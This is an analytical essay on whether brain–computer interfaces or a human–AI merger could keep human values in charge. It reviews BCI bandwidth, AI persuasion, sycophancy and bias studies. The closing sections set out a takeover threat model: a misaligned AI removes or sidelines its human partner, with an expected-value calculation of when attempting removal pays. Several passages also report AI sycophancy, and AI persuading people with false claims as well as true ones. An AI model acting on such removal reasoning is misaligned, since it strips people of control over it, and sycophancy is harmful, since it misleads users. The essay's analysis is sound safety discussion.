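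Sixteen waking hours contain 57,600 seconds, so at 10 bits per second a person produces

57,600 × 10 = 576,000 bits = 72,000 bytes

which is 72 kilobytes a day. Nobody keeps up the full rate all day, either. At one bit per character it would mean writing a novel of about 115,000 words between breakfast and bedtime.

The same conversion puts text from different sources on one scale. The table assumes five characters per word and one bit per character.

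| Source of the text | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing | 22 | 1.8 |
| Harrell's speech implant, as of 2024 | 32 | 2.7 |
| Neuralink typing, best reported | 40 | 3.3 |
| Fast typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's goal for speech | 140 | 11.7 |
| Ordinary speech | 160 | 13.3 |

If Neuralink reached its goal, a patient who cannot speak would regain nearly the speed of ordinary conversation, but a healthy user would gain nothing over talking to a computer. Zheng and Meister make the same point about Musk's plans, suggesting that a telephone would work as well as a bundle of electrodes.

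One of several decent objections to their estimate is that the figure depends on how well the estimator can predict the behaviour. *Think Fast*, from the rival implant company Paradromics, puts transcribed human speech at about 40 bits per second, three times the figure in the table. Estimates that use less of the context count more of each sentence as new information.

Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object in *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (2025) that the estimate covers deliberate choices but not the continuous control of the body. A person walking over rough ground, for example, constantly makes small adjustments without deciding to. This is a good objection to a claim about everything the brain does, but it matters less for a merger of aims, unless the AI also needs information about how the person controls her body.

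Behaviour might also be a poor guide to thought. Bashkansky imagines that by 2030 her headband will send encoded thoughts straight to an AI, including mental images that are hard to put into words. Someone who can picture a room in an instant may need minutes to describe it. But people tend to overestimate how much detail they have in mind, as they discover when they try to draw a bicycle from memory. It is unclear how much a direct link could extract beyond what people can say or draw.

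Paradromics claims more than 200 bits per second for its implant, but the company measured this by playing sounds to sheep and working out from their brain activity what they had heard. The test shows that electrodes can pick up information quickly when the senses deliver it quickly, but not that a sheep or a person can produce 200 bits per second to communicate.

Much of the slowness in the link between people and computers comes from the people. Even if Zheng and Meister's estimate is 100 times too low, a person would process only 7.2 megabytes in a full waking day, about the size of a couple of phone photographs. An AI could still produce text far faster than its human partner could take it in.

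It is also doubtful that sharing values needs much bandwidth, and slow speech was not the problem in families that mixed conquerors and conquered. A couple who talk for an hour a day at 10 bits per second exchange about 49 megabytes in thirty years, which is enough for some couples to end up with the same politics and religion.

### Movements, words and wants

A cursor decoder produces the same output for a generous purchase as for a spiteful one, because the hand movements are the same. A speech decoder works on attempted speech, so it would transmit a lie as accurately as the truth. Like a telephone, these devices carry values only insofar as their users express them.

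Researchers have started to decode words that people think but don't say. Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner Speech in Motor Cortex and Implications for Speech Neuroprostheses*, decoded imagined sentences with up to 74 per cent accuracy. They also tested a safeguard that keeps the system locked until the user thinks of a password. Decoding inner speech reaches further into a person's private life than typing does, but inner speech is still speech, and people often deceive themselves in it.

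Passive BCIs, which monitor states such as attention, tiredness or emotion without waiting for a command, come closer to carrying values. In *Neuroadaptive Technology Enables Implicit Cursor Control* (2016), Thorsten Zander, who coined the term "passive BCI", and his colleagues describe an experiment in which participants wore scalp electrodes and watched a cursor move around a grid. The computer detected how their brains responded to each move and learned which moves they judged good. It then steered the cursor towards the target, although the participants didn't know that they were influencing it.

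That signal is an evaluation, which is much closer to a value than an intended movement is. But the experimenters had told everyone where the cursor should go, so the brain response showed whether a move served the assigned goal, not whether the person cared about that goal or would have chosen it. Similarly, Erler and Müller write that even a working attention monitor may not reveal whether a student is concentrating on the lesson or on a phone.

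### Long's proposal

The strongest case that a BCI could help with values doesn't require a merger. Long distinguishes three uses that people tend to conflate: improving human intelligence, merging with AI, and supplying data for aligning AI. His proposal is about the third. An AI trained on what people write has only their sentences to learn from. Adding recordings of the writers' brains would give it more, and perhaps better, data about how they think.

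Long suggests several uses for the recordings. Developers could train a model to predict brain activity along with text, in the hope that it would learn to reason more like a human. They could also add brain signals to people's ratings of an AI's answers. A rater who clicks "good" might have found the answer funny, a bit cruel and probably false, and the brain signals might distinguish these reactions. More ambitiously, researchers could use brain data to rule out some hypotheses about what people value, since two hypotheses may predict the same choices but different brain activity.

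All of this needs only read access, so nobody would have to let an AI write to a brain. Long also thinks that useful early experiments could use existing scalp or optical sensors, even though their readings are far blurrier than an implant's. Zander makes a similar case in the podcast episode *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals*, though he co-founded a company in the field and would benefit if he were right. In *WBE and DRL*, Gwern proposes using brain data to guide ordinary machine learning towards imitating an average brain rather than any particular person's. This is less like marriage, which joins particular people, but for aligning an AI with humanity it might work better than imitating one individual.

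A harder problem is whether anything in the brain corresponds to "this person's values". There is some evidence that something does, in a modest sense. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad offered monkeys different amounts of two juices and found neurons that tracked how much an animal valued the offer, whichever juice it was (*Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, 2006). Hayden and Niv argue that such findings have other explanations and that a brain could make choices without computing values at all, perhaps by learning which action to take in which situation (*The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex*, 2021). Even if the monkeys' neurons do encode value, a passing preference for one juice is very different from caring about honesty.

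Long could reply that his proposal doesn't need a separate store of values. Cursor decoders work even though nobody knows what most of the individual neurons do, so a value decoder might also work from scattered correlations. I think this reply fails at calibration. A cursor decoder learns from trials in which engineers know where the target was, but nobody knows the right answer for a person's values.

 

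Researchers could use people's own reports as the correct answers when interpreting brain data, but those reports are available without a brain–computer interface. Brain data would then help mainly where it revealed something the reports had missed, and those findings would be the hardest to check.

The pseudonymous writer niplav makes a different objection in a reply to the forum question *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*. In niplav's view, the difficulty is making an AI aim at anything in particular, and better information about human values doesn't solve that. An AI could understand perfectly what people want and still pursue something else, as many conquerors did. Long's data would therefore be most useful to developers who already had a reliable way of giving an AI its aims. The data might also come too late, as *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment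 Workshop January 2023* warns that the hardware may not be ready before AGI arrives.

### When AI fills the gaps

AI is already part of the channel, because brain signals are too noisy to give clean text. A typical decoder chooses the sentence s with the highest value of

P(signal | s) × P(s)

The first factor is the probability of the recorded brain activity if the user was attempting that sentence. The second is the probability that a language model assigns to the sentence without using the recording.

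Suppose a user wants tea with salt. The signal favours "salt" over "milk" by three to one, but the language model rates "milk" as fifty times more likely. Combined, they favour "milk" by about seventeen to one, so the screen shows a request for tea with milk. The language model removes errors from ordinary sentences but can introduce them into unusual ones. Because these errors always shift the sentence towards what people normally say, a person's most distinctive wishes are most at risk.

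Context and correction reduce the danger. Harrell's researchers later gave the language model his recent sentences, which would help someone who had just been discussing salted tea. He can also rate a decoded sentence, and they added the option "one word wrong" at his request. As long as he can see the sentence and reject it, we can reasonably call the words his.

AI can help with actions too. Lee and colleagues at UCLA tested this in *Brain–Computer Interface Control with Artificial Intelligence Copilots* (2025), using a cap of scalp electrodes. An AI co-pilot inferred which of eight targets the user was aiming for and helped steer the cursor there. A paralysed participant hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate. With another co-pilot, he used a robotic arm to move blocks, which he couldn't do without help. The participant still chose the target, but the co-pilot could only help with goals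 its designers had anticipated, and it might hinder someone who wanted to leave the cursor in an empty corner.

Bradford Smith, the first person with ALS to receive Neuralink's implant, uses a chat program that follows a conversation and drafts replies for him, according to *This Patient's Neuralink Brain Implant Gets a Boost from Generative AI* (Regalado, MIT Technology Review, 2025). When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith picked the program's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots, and the computer spoke it in a copy of his voice.

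Smith endorsed the joke, and he would presumably have picked another reply if he had found it unkind, but he didn't think of it. If the program offers three replies, choosing one takes about 1.6 bits, while a sixty-character reply contains about 60. By that count, Smith supplied under 3 per cent of the information. Information isn't the same as authorship, since a diner who points at a menu has still ordered her own dinner, and politicians take responsibility for speeches they didn't write. But Smith's friends would learn less about him from a hundred such replies than from a few he had composed himself.

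He has good reason to accept the drafts, because typing is slow and conversations move on. The later Tesla Mag article *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* describes keyboard suggestions that let another patient correct errors in a few gestures. These tools improve patients' lives, but they also make it easier to accept the machine's suggestions than to reject them, and a company could exploit this. Erler and Müller warn that the makers of AI advisers might steer users towards choices that suit the company.

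Smith's case is fairly comfortable because he knows which words are suggestions and can ask whether he agrees with them. Cognitive integration would remove that safeguard, since he would have no particular reason to check a suggestion that felt like his own idea. Erler and Müller raise a related problem about responsibility. A command may come from the user's brain and still be an automatic thought that she could barely control, so tracing a sentence to her neurons doesn't prove that she meant it.

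### Only faster interaction?

niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, argues that most merger proposals amount to faster interaction with a computer. Anything a person could do through an implant to supervise an AI, such as rating its plans or inspecting its workings, she could also do at a keyboard. If no form of interaction makes an AI safe, doing it faster won't help much.

Speed also gives only a fixed advantage. If a BCI makes people twice as good at supervising an AI, the advantage is gone once the AI becomes twice as capable. A tenfold improvement would last a little over three years if AI capability doubled every year. People could improve the implants again, but they would need brain surgery to keep pace with improvements in software.

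This is a strong objection to the claim that BCIs would keep people safe from a misaligned AI, but it is less convincing as an argument that speed never matters. niplav concedes that quantity "can have a quality of its own", and became slightly more favourable to BCI research. Two people can run a business by exchanging letters by sea, but to sing a duet they need to respond to each other immediately. Similarly, an AI that gets a person's reaction every few seconds could change course while a plan is still forming, which is the kind of joint work Buterin wants.

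In Bashkansky's picture of 2027, she glances at a chart, a paragraph and some equations for about ten seconds each, and the AI fixes what bothered her about them. She could have typed each request, but most people wouldn't bother, so many of their small dissatisfactions would never reach the AI. A link that captured them could give human judgement more influence over the work, even if it didn't make anybody think faster.

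A drawback of the device she describes is that a language model would supply part of the message. She compares thoughts to a weak GPS signal in a city, which becomes useful once software combines it with a map and a planned route. The language model and the context are the map. Suppose her brain signals supply 2 bits per second and the device sends 100 words per minute, which contain about 8 bits per second. The model has then supplied roughly three-quarters of the information that distinguishes her instructions from others she might have given. Engineers can make such a link faster by reading more from the brain or by having the model guess more, and the second is much easier.

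## Which way influence runs between people and the AI they work with

Nobody has merged with an AI in the way Altman or Buterin hopes, but hundreds of millions of people talk to one every week. When they write, argue or make decisions with it, they form human–AI teams, the closest equivalent to a mixed household that researchers can observe today. Merging is more likely to preserve human values if the AI in these teams adapts to the person at least as much as the person adapts to it.

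In most experiments so far, only the person changed, partly because the researchers kept the AI fixed. The results may therefore exaggerate how one-sided the influence would be in a real partnership.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to reply to an online discussion about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's early GPT-3 model, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. For some of these writers, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media was good for society, and for the rest, that it was bad. Both their posts and their answers to a survey later in the session leaned toward the assistant's position.

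The researchers chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views and made the assistant very one-sided, because they wanted to know what such a tool could do. The result therefore doesn't estimate how an ordinary writing assistant influences people.

In early trials, GPT-3 started agreeing with writers who argued strongly against its assigned position. To keep the assistant one-sided, the researchers had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Without it, GPT-3 was more easily swayed than the writer. This is mildly reassuring about language models, but less so about the companies that run them, since any of these companies could add such an instruction.

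*Reactive Writers* (2026) plausibly explains how an assistant like this affects people. It examined 1,291 writing sessions and found that writers stopped searching their memories for ideas and instead judged and built on the ideas the AI suggested. The AI's suggestions can therefore determine what an essay is about even when the writer rejects many of them.

People also seem reluctant to use the veto. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political propositions, as a rating, some bullet points or a paragraph. An AI turned each answer into a paragraph, and the researchers asked the participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23 per cent of the paragraphs, mostly very lightly.

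Even participants who had given only a rating left the AI's paragraph unchanged more than 70 per cent of the time. The paragraphs may have been accurate, but a rating contains no reasons, so the AI must have supplied the reasons, much as it supplies the wording for implant users who pick from drafted replies. We can't tell from this whether the participants believed those reasons a week later.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people writing with short suggestions from GPT-4o relied on them less when the researchers presented the AI as having values. If this holds up, people accept suggestions partly because they mistakenly think of the assistant as a tool with no point of view, which they wouldn't assume about a spouse. Labeling the assistant as having values might therefore restore some of the caution that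 people already have with each other, although a writer can still absorb an idea from a suggestion she rejects.

### Learning a partner's mistakes

An AI can change someone's judgement without arguing for anything. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed this in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. One of them went like this:

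1. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. They answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time, when the right figure was 50.
2. The researchers trained an AI on these answers. It answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.
3. New participants judged the faces by themselves, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

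Before they interacted with the AI, the new participants answered "more sad" about half the time. They learned the AI's bias, and by the last block of trials they answered "more sad" 61 per cent of the time, even though they gave these answers before seeing the AI's.

Another group did the same task with human partners, so this is one of the few studies that directly compare an AI with a human companion. This group's answers hardly changed. Participants changed their minds in about 33 per cent of disagreements with the AI and 11 per cent of disagreements with a person. Part of the difference came from the label, because people also became more biased when the researchers told them that human answers came from an AI. The rest came from the AI's answers, which were more biased than the human ones.

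People also influenced the AI. In the second step, it learned a slight human bias, exaggerated it and passed it on to different people. The exaggeration seems to depend on how inconsistent the human answers are. When the researchers added a 3 per cent bias to otherwise correct answers, the AI reproduced it at 3 per cent, but when they added the same bias to random answers, it classified every group of faces as sad. People's moral judgements are also inconsistent, so an AI that learned values from them might exaggerate any bias in them. This is a guess, because the experiments didn't test moral judgements.

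An AI can also improve someone's judgement. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm made their own estimates more accurate, while working with a biased one made them biased. In a follow-up, the biased algorithm overestimated by about 25 percentage points and shifted people's own estimates by about 5, roughly a fifth of its error. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally, which suggests that people may not notice when an algorithm is biasing their judgement.

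The algorithms in the dots experiment followed fixed rules, so they could not learn from participants, however often the participants were right. The experiment measures how readily people learn from such algorithms.

### Borrowed words

The best evidence of influence outside the laboratory concerns vocabulary. Certain words, such as "delve", used to appear unusually often in ChatGPT's writing. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for these words in about 737,000 hours of unscripted podcasts, where speakers can't simply paste in AI text. They estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by using other words that ChatGPT doesn't overuse and whose frequency had followed a similar trend before its release.

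In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44 per cent above that estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common. Speakers could have picked up the words from each other or from AI-written articles, but the timing makes a general change in fashion an unlikely explanation.

In an experiment with 496 people, a short chat with a chatbot influenced the words they used afterwards. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

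This is a small case of something close to cognitive integration, and it required no implant. A participant who said "mug" presumably experienced it as her own word. The example is harmless, and people pick up words from each other at about the same rate. But it is a reason to doubt that people will always be able to tell which of their thoughts began with an AI.

Newspapers and social media then made "delve" notorious as a sign of AI writing, and podcasters began to avoid it. In the latest recordings, its use was 15 per cent below the estimate in science and technology and 35 per cent below in a general sample of podcasts. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, remained more common than before. Later OpenAI models also used "delve" less than human writers do. So people changed the AI's vocabulary as well, probably because the company responded to their public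 complaints. No single user could have done this in a chat.

### Persuasion at full speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can deliberately change people's opinions. Across four experiments and 18,978 text conversations, AI systems and human persuaders tried to persuade people to adopt positions on British policy or donate to charity. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

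The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, which narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length. It normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Its advantage seems to come mostly from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation. Their accuracy matters much less, because false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones and participants could barely tell them apart.

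That result bears on brain implants, because if AI persuades by the volume of what it writes, the faster link that Buterin wants for guiding an AI would also help the AI to persuade. The slower link people use now may protect their opinions. But an AI that already writes faster than people read may gain little from writing even faster.

The AI was also better at raising money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who talked to professional canvassers. Donating is closer to acting on a value than answering a survey is. But the AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, so it may have convinced people that giving would help children without making them care more about children.

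The same caution applies to the policy results. Someone who learns that a policy is cheaper than she thought may support it because of values she has held all her life. The AI was also arguing for positions that people had assigned it, which makes it more like a hired advocate than a conqueror.

Most of the effect had also disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

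But a person in a close partnership with an AI would have many conversations with it. If each conversation only renewed the effect of the last, someone who talked to the AI about an issue every week would stay about 13 points from where she started while the talks continued. If the 1.9 points left over from each conversation added up instead, forty conversations would move her 76 points, which is absurd on a 100-point scale. The true figure for regular conversations could easily be well above 1.9, but a study of single conversations can't measure it.

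### What the AI takes from its user

An AI adapts to a particular user mainly through that person's instructions, the conversation so far and, in many assistants, a stored profile. Like the memories of Cheong's AI companions, these normally stay outside the model, so another person who uses the same model with an empty profile will find no trace of the first user.

This adaptation often makes an AI more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then tested how several models answered requests for personal advice with and without the students' histories. A memory profile of the student increased overly agreeable answers by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT 4.1 Mini,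 but had no significant effect on GPT 5.1.

How an AI stores its memories also affects how sycophantic it is. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares models that use a memory system with models that read the old chats. Across three memory systems and five models, using a memory system made the models more sycophantic. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from the chats, possibly because it keeps the user's opinions but drops the hesitations around them.

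In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as a fault only when the AI endorsed something it should have corrected or challenged. They tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised this inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

### Agreeing with someone without sharing their values

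An AI can agree with its user without wanting what the user wants, so sycophancy alone doesn't show that influence runs from person to AI, or that the AI is becoming more like its user. Similarly, the governor of a conquered people may attend the local festivals and praise the local gods but still send the taxes home. To find out whether he has taken on his subjects' values, we would have to see what he does when they aren't watching, or when pleasing them conflicts with another of his goals.

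A sycophantic AI does badly on the same test. It may support a socialist's view of taxation in the morning and a libertarian's in the afternoon, so it can't have adopted both. Its tendency to please whoever it is talking to stays the same all day. If that tendency counts as a value, it came from the AI's training, not from either user.

One of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results fits this reading. Inappropriate agreement also rose when the models read a conversation with someone other than the current user. That shouldn't have happened if the models were adopting the current user's views. It seems more likely that any reminder of a human personality made them more agreeable.

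Jain and colleagues separately measured perspective sycophancy, which is closer to adoption. An AI shows it when it explains a political question from the user's point of view, whether or not it praises the user. This increased only when the model could infer the student's politics from the chats, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. The model was using what it had learned about the user, but in the terms used earlier, this was a change in the information it had, much like a good salesman learning how his customers see the world.

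*OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, separates sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about values, where the AI goes along with an exaggerated version of what the user cares about. For example, an AI might tell a user who values loyalty that loyalty always comes first. She would still hold her own value, though in a cruder form, and would have absorbed nothing from the AI.

Sycophancy is nearly the opposite of absorption in this respect, but it isn't a good way to preserve human values. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel, and increased their trust in the AI and dependence on it. A spouse would often have told them they were in the wrong.

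People can change an AI's lasting tendencies by rating answers, because companies use those ratings to train their models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human ratings and found that raters had been teaching models to flatter, though only slightly. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, but most often the two answers were equally agreeable.

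The margin also depended on whom the company asked, and how. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, votes collected on an open website favoured agreement by 23 points, while a collection that sampled people from five countries to study their different values went against it by 2 points. A company can therefore choose which human tendencies its next model picks up by choosing its raters. No couple has comparable control over what their children pick up, though a state that decides who runs the schools comes close.

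### What lasts and what spreads

The table compares the changes that these studies measured.

| What changed | Size | Latest check | How it can reach others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's choice of words | 58 per cent used the chatbot's word, 23 per cent the alternative | Three minutes later in the experiment; more than three years after ChatGPT's release in the podcasts | People repeat the words to each other |
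| A person's judgement of faces | "More sad" rose from 50 to 61 per cent | Same session | Their answers could train the next AI |
| A person's policy opinions | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points left after five to ten months | The same AI can talk to millions of people |
| An AI's inappropriate agreement | About 7 percentage points, with a user profile | Lasts while the AI keeps reading the profile | It doesn't, unless a company uses the chats for training |

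Word choice seems to change most easily, perhaps because people have little reason to prefer "cup" to "mug". When they do have a reason, as they did with "delve", they can change back. Opinions shift a good deal at first and then mostly return to where they were. The table has no row for values because none of these experiments measured them directly.

An AI can also change a population's average opinion more than spouses do, even if it moves each person less, because it can move many people in the same direction. Suppose that in each of a million couples, one partner moves the other's opinion of some policy by 10 points, with either direction equally likely. The shifts would mostly cancel, so the average opinion among the million people who moved would typically change by only about 0.01 points. If one AI moved each of a million people by 1.9 points in the same direction, their average would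 change by the full 1.9 points.

Yakura and colleagues describe the same asymmetry as a hub with spokes, where many people talk to a few AI systems. In their simulation, a hub that always favoured one word influenced even people who had never talked to it. The AI's influence would also cancel out if rival campaigns used it for opposite sides, or if it mostly echoed each user's own opinion. The most worrying influence comes from habits that an AI shows with everyone and that nobody chose.

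Altman shares some of this worry. He is more concerned about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover, according to the introduction to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Katja Grace argues in world spirit sock stack's *Partial value takeover without world takeover* that an AI that talks to billions of people could spread its unusual values without seizing power, by taking them for granted in conversation or implying that admired people hold them.

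Grace distinguishes surface values, such as liking opera or wanting to live with one's extended family, from deeper ones that may stay the same for centuries. She thinks surface values are easier to change, and that in the worst case people could lose nearly everything they care about this way, though she isn't confident of it. Past conquests give her view some support, since conquered peoples often changed their dress, language and religion but still wanted safety and a future for their children.

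Knowing more about a person doesn't clearly make an AI more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting results. One group of researchers found that messages fitted to someone's psychological profile worked significantly better, while another found only small effects. If the second group is right, an AI that knows its partner intimately may be no more able to change her opinions than one that has just met her and has plenty of facts.

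### Looking for changes in values

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) came closest to searching directly for changed values. In *Who's in Charge?*, they used Anthropic's model Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They define values as deeper principles that guide someone across many situations. They looked for cases in which the AI might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgements for the user, or take over actions that ought to express the user's values.

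Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. An example of a severe case is a user who systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent, than in those about software, where they were below 1 per cent. The overall figures are fairly reassuring, although two of the four researchers work for Anthropic and an AI from the same company did the classifying. (It usually came within one grade of human raters.)

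Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent a user had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case of distorted value judgements.

This last result is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers recognised distorted judgements partly by regret or resentment in the same conversation, and people often don't come back to complain. More importantly, people whose values had really changed would have nothing to regret, so complete absorption would look like satisfaction. The user who wrote "it wasn't me" still had her old values and could see that the message didn't fit them.

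Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to conversations in general. Perhaps they enjoyed flattery, or wanted someone else to decide for them, as people reasonably do with doctors. If a company trained its next model on such ratings, users would be shaping the AI to make more of their decisions.

An AI could also help people understand their own values better. The lowest grade on Sharma and colleagues' scale describes an AI that offers several perspectives and helps users clarify what they care about, as a good friend would. But even when a transcript shows that an AI asked thoughtful questions, it may not show whether they made the user think harder.

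Most of these studies ran for minutes or weeks, and the longest follow-up of individuals was ten months, whereas a marriage can last for decades. The participants were often paid strangers, and none had an implant. A merger might change people much more, because the AI would always be there and its suggestions might feel like their own ideas. Or it might change them less, if people got used to the AI's opinions, as they do to a relative's, and stopped paying attention.

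In a better test, people and their AI would answer the same questions about values, including choices that require giving something up, repeatedly over several years. The AI's training would also have to respond to the person, because otherwise its values couldn't move towards theirs, however long they worked together.

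## Whether the human part could set the goals of the whole

In the human–AI teams that researchers have studied so far, the person changed more than the AI did. That is a bad sign for merging with something much smarter than people. But Elon Musk argues that the smarter partner need not set the goals, and his argument is the best reason to hope that a merger would absorb AI into humanity.

### The third layer

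In April 2017 Musk tweeted that he hoped Neuralink would "avoid AI becoming other." *Elon Musk Invented Neuralink Because He's Worried About a Terminator-Style Attack* (Shen, 2017) explained "other" as something like Skynet, the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Tim Urban, a blogger who had interviewed Musk, explained the reasoning at length that year in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*.

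Musk divides the brain into two layers. The limbic system, a group of structures deep inside it, produces urges and feelings such as hunger and fear. The cortex, the folded outer sheet, thinks and plans. AI would become a third layer, connected through a BCI. With the missing steps filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. The limbic system supplies much of what people want, although the cortex is far more intelligent.
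2. The cortex nevertheless spends much of its effort on getting the limbic system what it wants.
3. So a more intelligent layer can serve a less intelligent one without taking over its goals.
4. AI could have the same relationship to the cortex as the cortex has to the limbic system.

Therefore, a merged person could keep human goals and pursue them with much greater intelligence.

Musk returned to this in 2024, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked what use a superintelligent species would have for humans. He suggests in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* that people could be a "source of will." His main example is sex, to which the cortex devotes enormous effort, usually with no thought of having children, because the limbic system enjoys it. Phones and laptops, which Musk regards as a primitive third layer, now help through dating apps. He thinks that in a benign future,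 AI might simply be trying to make the human limbic system happy.

This argument is better than it may sound. Hunger is a simple drive, but it makes even a professor of mathematics stop to eat several times a day. If simple wants can direct that much intelligence, then w, the weight on human values, could stay high in a merged agent whose thinking was almost entirely artificial. The bird in Wiblin's plane would then have a useful role, because it could choose the destination.

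### Why the cortex serves the limbic system

The anatomy in Musk's argument is dated. In *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020), Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen explain that evolution did not stack a thinking brain on top of an older emotional one. Musk's argument can still hold, because it requires only that some parts of a mind supply desires and cleverer parts serve them.

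A harder problem is that the more intelligent parts seem to produce goals of their own. Fridman objected that people also seek power and try to relieve suffering. Musk replied that the desire for power is probably limbic too, but he agreed that some goals are "fairly cerebral", such as his own interest in understanding the universe. Monks give up sex and hunger strikers refuse food for such goals. If the cortex can add goals and sometimes overrule the limbic ones, the analogy suggests that an AI layer could do the same to the cortex.

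Even when the cortex does serve older urges, it does so for reasons that would not apply to an AI. The cortex and the limbic system developed together in one body. Neither can leave it, and both die if it starves. The limbic system can also make people miserable when they ignore it, as hunger does to people on diets. Developers train an AI separately, and it may have aims that human hunger and fear did not help to shape. It could also go on running in a data centre after its human partner had died.

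niplav calls the limbic comparison "leaky" because the limbic system isn't best modelled as a more intelligent optimizer than the cortex with different goals. (An optimizer searches for ways to bring about some outcome.) In Musk's picture the cortex is the more intelligent layer, so niplav seems to have the two the wrong way round, but the objection still holds. Nothing in an ordinary brain resembles the arrival of a stronger optimizer that already has goals.

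An AI that could write to the brain might make the limbic system happy by stimulating it directly, without providing food, company or sex. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats with electrodes in certain parts of the brain would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate themselves. Musk's own example partly illustrates the problem, because people who use contraception already satisfy an urge while avoiding the reproduction it evolved to bring about.

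### The aligned-or-misaligned dilemma

Suppose the AI does arrive with goals of its own. Anyone who wants to merge for safety then faces a dilemma.

If the AI is already aligned, people don't need the merger for safety.

A misaligned AI has a reason to bypass or remove the human part, because a person who can change its plans might stop it from achieving its goals. This is true for almost any goal the AI might have, which is why niplav calls removal a convergent instrumental strategy. niplav concludes that merging can help only if the AI is already aligned or is not a maximizer, an agent that always tries to get as much as possible of whatever it values.

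Musk told Urban that the more separate AI is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them. Dynastic marriages suggest that closeness can also give one party the opportunity to turn on the other. Catherine the Great began as a minor German princess, married the heir to the Russian throne and adopted his country's language and church. Although she had become thoroughly Russian, she overthrew her husband in 1762, about six months after he became emperor.

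An AI could remove the person from control nonviolently by leaving her connected but making the important decisions without her, much as officials do with a figurehead monarch.

### Replies to the dilemma

The dilemma treats alignment as all or nothing, but an AI could share some human aims and lack others. Suppose an AI values the best outcome it could get alone at 100, sharing control with a person at 60, and a failed attempt to remove her at 0. If an attempt succeeds with probability s, it is worth

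100 × s + 0 × (1 − s) = 100s

on average, so the AI gains by trying only if s is above 0.6. If its aims overlap with hers so much that it values sharing control at 95, it gains only if s is above 0.95.

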